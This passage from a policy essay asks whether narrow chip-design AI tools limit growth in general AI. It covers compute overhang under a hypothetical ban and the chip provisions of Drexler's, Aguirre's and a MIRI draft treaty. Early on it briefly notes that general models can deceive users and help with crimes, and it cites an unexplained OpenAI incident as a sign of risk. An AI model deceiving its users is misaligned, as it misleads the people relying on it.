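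The evidence also doesn't support the fallback claim that such dangers are trivial compared with the effect of the compute. The documented gains from narrow design tools are worth only days of progress, so the danger they add through compute may also be small. Nobody has measured the risk from a general agent in the same job, but the OpenAI incident suggests it isn't negligible.

However, a company that uses a narrow tool for layout and general agents for everything else has removed the risk from only one job. The tool also gives the company no control over what happens to the chips. The finished chips work the same way whether a person, a narrow tool or a general model arranged the circuits. A general model trained on them can deceive its users, make mistakes in any field and help with any crime within its abilities.

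Drexler makes a similar distinction in the preface to his report. He concludes that problems about what advanced AI systems might choose to do are relatively tractable, which leaves the question of what people might choose to do with the systems' capabilities. In a talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference series, he said that a technology base is not itself an agent, but that its products include agents.

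### Three readings of "no protection"

People who say that narrowness gives no protection could mean at least three things, and each needs different premises.

| Reading | What it needs | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| No protection of any kind | Premise 6, with no exceptions | No |
| No protection against growth in general capability | Premises 1 to 5, and narrow tools that find gains as large as general designers would | Partly |
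| Less protection than supporters of narrow AI suppose | Premises 1 to 5 to some degree, and supporters who have overlooked the compute | Yes, for some supporters |

The claim that narrowness gives no protection at all fails along with premise 6. The claim that it doesn't limit growth in general capability is more plausible. It would be true if a narrow tool and a general model produced identical designs, but their designs would probably differ. The biggest past gains came from chip architecture, and the evidence that AI can improve architecture involves general systems. These systems also benefit more from extra compute than a fixed layout tool does. A design gain from a narrow tool can therefore still reach general models, but it will probably be smaller.

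Narrowness may protect less than some of its supporters suppose. Someone who reasons that a chip-design tool is harmless because it can't hold a conversation overlooks that the better chips it helps design can also be used to build general AI. But some of the best-known proposals for narrow AI also limit compute or chip research, which suggests that they don't rely on narrowness alone.

### Whether the argument proves too much

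A natural objection is that almost everything contributes to general AI. Power stations run the data centres, banks lend the money to build them, and human engineers design most of each chip. If a narrow tool gives no protection because general AI benefits from it, the same seems to be true of a wind farm. Chan and colleagues note that better chips have long made better chip-design tools possible, so the feedback isn't new either.

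The objection does not refute the weaker conclusion. A wind farm that supplies a data centre does raise general capability a little, and it is not absurd to say so. The absurd step is to claim that anything which contributes to general AI is unsafe or should be restricted. None of the premises supports that claim, which would require comparing the harms and benefits of each input.

Someone could reply that chip tools are a special case because they differ from wind farms in size, speed and exclusive control.

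There would be no compute without electricity, but almost as much as there is now without AlphaChip. At the margin, though, a good chip tool can matter more than a power station. When wafers are the binding constraint, as they seem to be in late 2026, 1% more performance per wafer adds about 1% to installed compute, while 1% more electricity adds almost nothing. The same is true of human engineers' work, such as the shorter number formats behind a 32-fold gain in Dally's breakdown.

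A chip design must be verified, manufactured and installed whether it comes from a program or an engineer. This reduces the program's speed advantage, even though a company can copy a program overnight and a new engineer needs years of training. Chan and colleagues give this delay as a reason to worry more about software, where developers can put an improvement to use almost at once.

Exclusive control is the best of the three replies. A company can keep a design tool to itself and get better chips than its rivals, whereas electricity is available from many suppliers. But this advantage tends to spread. Google sells access to its TPUs, and every chip designer depends on other companies' factories and machines. Forethought expects that rapid progress driven by software alone would concentrate power among those who own AI chips and algorithms. If progress also needed better chip technology,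 power would be spread more widely, including to the semiconductor industries of countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

These replies distinguish a chip tool from a wind farm fairly well, but not from a team of good engineers. Chan and colleagues suggest a better dividing line, which is how much of the work AI does in producing its next generation. That would single out general systems that take over a growing share of research, and would group a fixed layout tool with ordinary engineering software.

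One could also accept the comparison with engineers and restrict both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes this position in a draft treaty that would restrict the design of better AI chips, whether by people or by AI.

### Comparing narrow tools by what they produce

Narrow tools differ greatly in how easily general AI can use their output. The table compares four of them.

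| Tool | Output | Route to general AI | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-layout tool | Better accelerators | Developers train and run models on them | Manufacturing delays and small gains |
| Trading model | Money | The owner buys chips or hires researchers | Other buyers want the same scarce chips |
| Fusion controller | Stable plasma, and perhaps one day electricity | Power for data centres | Fusion plants must first work commercially |
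| Protein-structure predictor | The shapes of proteins | Mostly indirect, through sales or training data | Protein shapes can't run a model |

Money is the output most easily put to other uses. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000. At that price, a trading profit of $100 million would buy about 3,200 chips. If training used 40% of their capacity, they could perform roughly 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to reach the European threshold for models with systemic risk. Power and buildings would add to the cost. High-Flyer's trading business paid for its chips in much this way before its founder started DeepSeek.

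A trading model may add little to the world's compute, even if it adds a lot to its owner's. When factories can't meet demand, the owner gets chips by outbidding someone else. Trading profits also come partly from other traders, who could have spent the money on chips. A chip-layout tool is less flexible, but it gets more computing out of each wafer, so it can raise the world's total. Which tool matters more depends on whether the concern is general capability overall or one company's power.

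Electricity is nearly as fungible as money, but the fusion controller is far from helping to produce any. Chips are also scarce, so extra power would currently do little for AI except at particular sites. That could change within a few years if chip factories catch up with demand.

Of the four tools, the protein predictor contributes least to general AI, because biologists can use a protein's shape to look for drugs, but nobody can use it in place of a chip to train a language model. It isn't necessarily the safest, though, because knowledge of proteins could also help someone design a toxin, and that harm wouldn't depend on general AI. The fungibility of a tool's output therefore measures only the risk that comes through general AI.

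### A ban on general models that leaves chip tools legal

Suppose governments ban the training of new general models for five years. Companies can still run their existing models, and chip-design tools remain legal because they are narrow. If companies keep buying chips, compute accumulates. When governments repeal the ban, or someone breaks it, training restarts with more compute available than when it stopped.

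The table shows how large the jump could be if algorithms don't improve during the ban. It converts compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index as before, then converts those points into time at the recent pace of 15.5 points a year.

| Growth of compute during the ban | Stock after five years (start = 100) | Jump available | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 points | None |
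| 30% a year | 371 | 8.5 points | About 7 months |
| 3.3-fold a year | 39,100 | 39 points | About 2.5 years |

A chip tool that made all of this compute 10% more powerful would add only 0.6 points in any row. Most of the accumulation would come from buying more chips and from other chip research, so banning the tool alone would achieve very little.

Researchers call the accumulated stock a hardware overhang, meaning far more hardware than current models fully use. The overhang argument against pausing AI development is that a pause would delay progress, but progress afterwards could be sudden. Society would then face several years' worth of new capabilities within months, with little chance to learn from the intermediate models.

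There are several good answers to this argument.

- A ban would remove many of the customers for new chips. OpenAI, for example, was using about half its compute for research and development in 2025.
- Chips last only a few years, so the stock would shrink if companies stopped replacing them.
- Developers would need time to learn how to train much larger models, and a single jump of several hundredfold might fail.
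- Even after the jump, models would be less capable than they would have been without a ban. At the recent pace, five years of normal progress would add about 78 points, twice as much as in the table's last row.

An overhang doesn't cancel the delay, but it can still make progress sudden. Gaining 39 points in a few months could be harder to handle than gaining 78 over five years, depending on what people do with the extra time. Scher and colleagues would lift restrictions only once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A jump after that would be much less worrying than one that began when a government secretly broke the ban.

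Demand might also fall only modestly, because companies would still want chips to run their existing models. Those chips could later support research as well as training. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Having 3.7 times as much compute could multiply that number by 3.7.

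Better algorithms could create a larger overhang than better chips. If research on algorithms continued through the ban and their efficiency kept tripling each year, five years of progress would be worth a 243-fold increase in compute, or about 36 points. That is about four times the jump from compute growing at 30% a year.

The overhang matters most if someone breaks the ban, because it shortens what Scher and colleagues call breakout time, the period between deciding to build a superintelligence and succeeding. They think that without AI chips or the industry that makes them, a country might take a decade or more to build what it needed. With the chips already in place, it might succeed quickly. A 10% gain from a chip tool is minor by comparison, since it would shorten a 100-day training run to 91 days.

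Chip design could also weaken a ban by making violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, partly because of the electricity these sites use. If new chips did twice as much work per watt, a hidden site could have twice the compute on the same power.

### What the proposals do about chip design

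Drexler's proposal leaves the route from chip-design tools to general AI open. He names chip design as one of many separate tasks in AI research, none of which needs an AI with universal competence, and he expects AI to take over more and more of them. He thinks basic AI technology can develop quickly without being a problem, as long as people manage its applications carefully. His main protection comes later, from advanced AI security services that could keep dangerous agents in check. The safety of narrow tools therefore depends heavily on whether those defences are ready in time.

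Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* favours narrow tools but would also cap the number of operations used to train and run a model. The caps limit how much general AI can gain from a chip-design tool, though they leave a lot of room. The training cap is about twice the number of operations used to train Grok 4, and better chips make every run below the cap cheaper.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to closing the route from narrow chip-design AI to general AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). The treaty, led by the United States and China, would act at several points between the chip tool and the general model.

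- **Chip design:** The treaty would restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips and into better ways of making them.
- **Production:** Inspectors would track new AI chips from the factory onwards, and the treaty's governing council could limit how many factories make each year.
- **Ownership:** Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.
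- **Training:** Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those above 10²² would need approval.

The cluster limit is measured in performance, so better chips wouldn't weaken it. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the training limit. The production limit would address the overhang directly by allowing companies to replace old chips and expand modestly but not build a stockpile. But it is optional, and the council would have to agree on it unanimously.

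The treaty would also encourage narrow AI. It would allow research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and industrial automation, and officials could let some narrow projects exceed the training limit. A chip-layout tool is also a specific application, but using it on an AI chip would count as restricted research. Scher and colleagues would therefore regulate the tool by what it produces, even though it is narrow.

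The treaty would still leave some gaps. Its technical body would decide whether "restricted" research on chip design was banned or only monitored. If it chose monitoring, better AI chips could still reach data centres. Companies could also keep improving layout tools on ordinary processors. Google's use of AlphaChip on its Axion CPU, for example, would probably remain legal. If the treaty collapsed, the improved tools would be ready for AI chips, although the new chips would still take many months to make.

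The treaty also depends on cooperation between the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither is worried enough yet to agree to it. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as making AI development more transparent, but those steps wouldn't stop gains from chip-design tools from reaching general AI.
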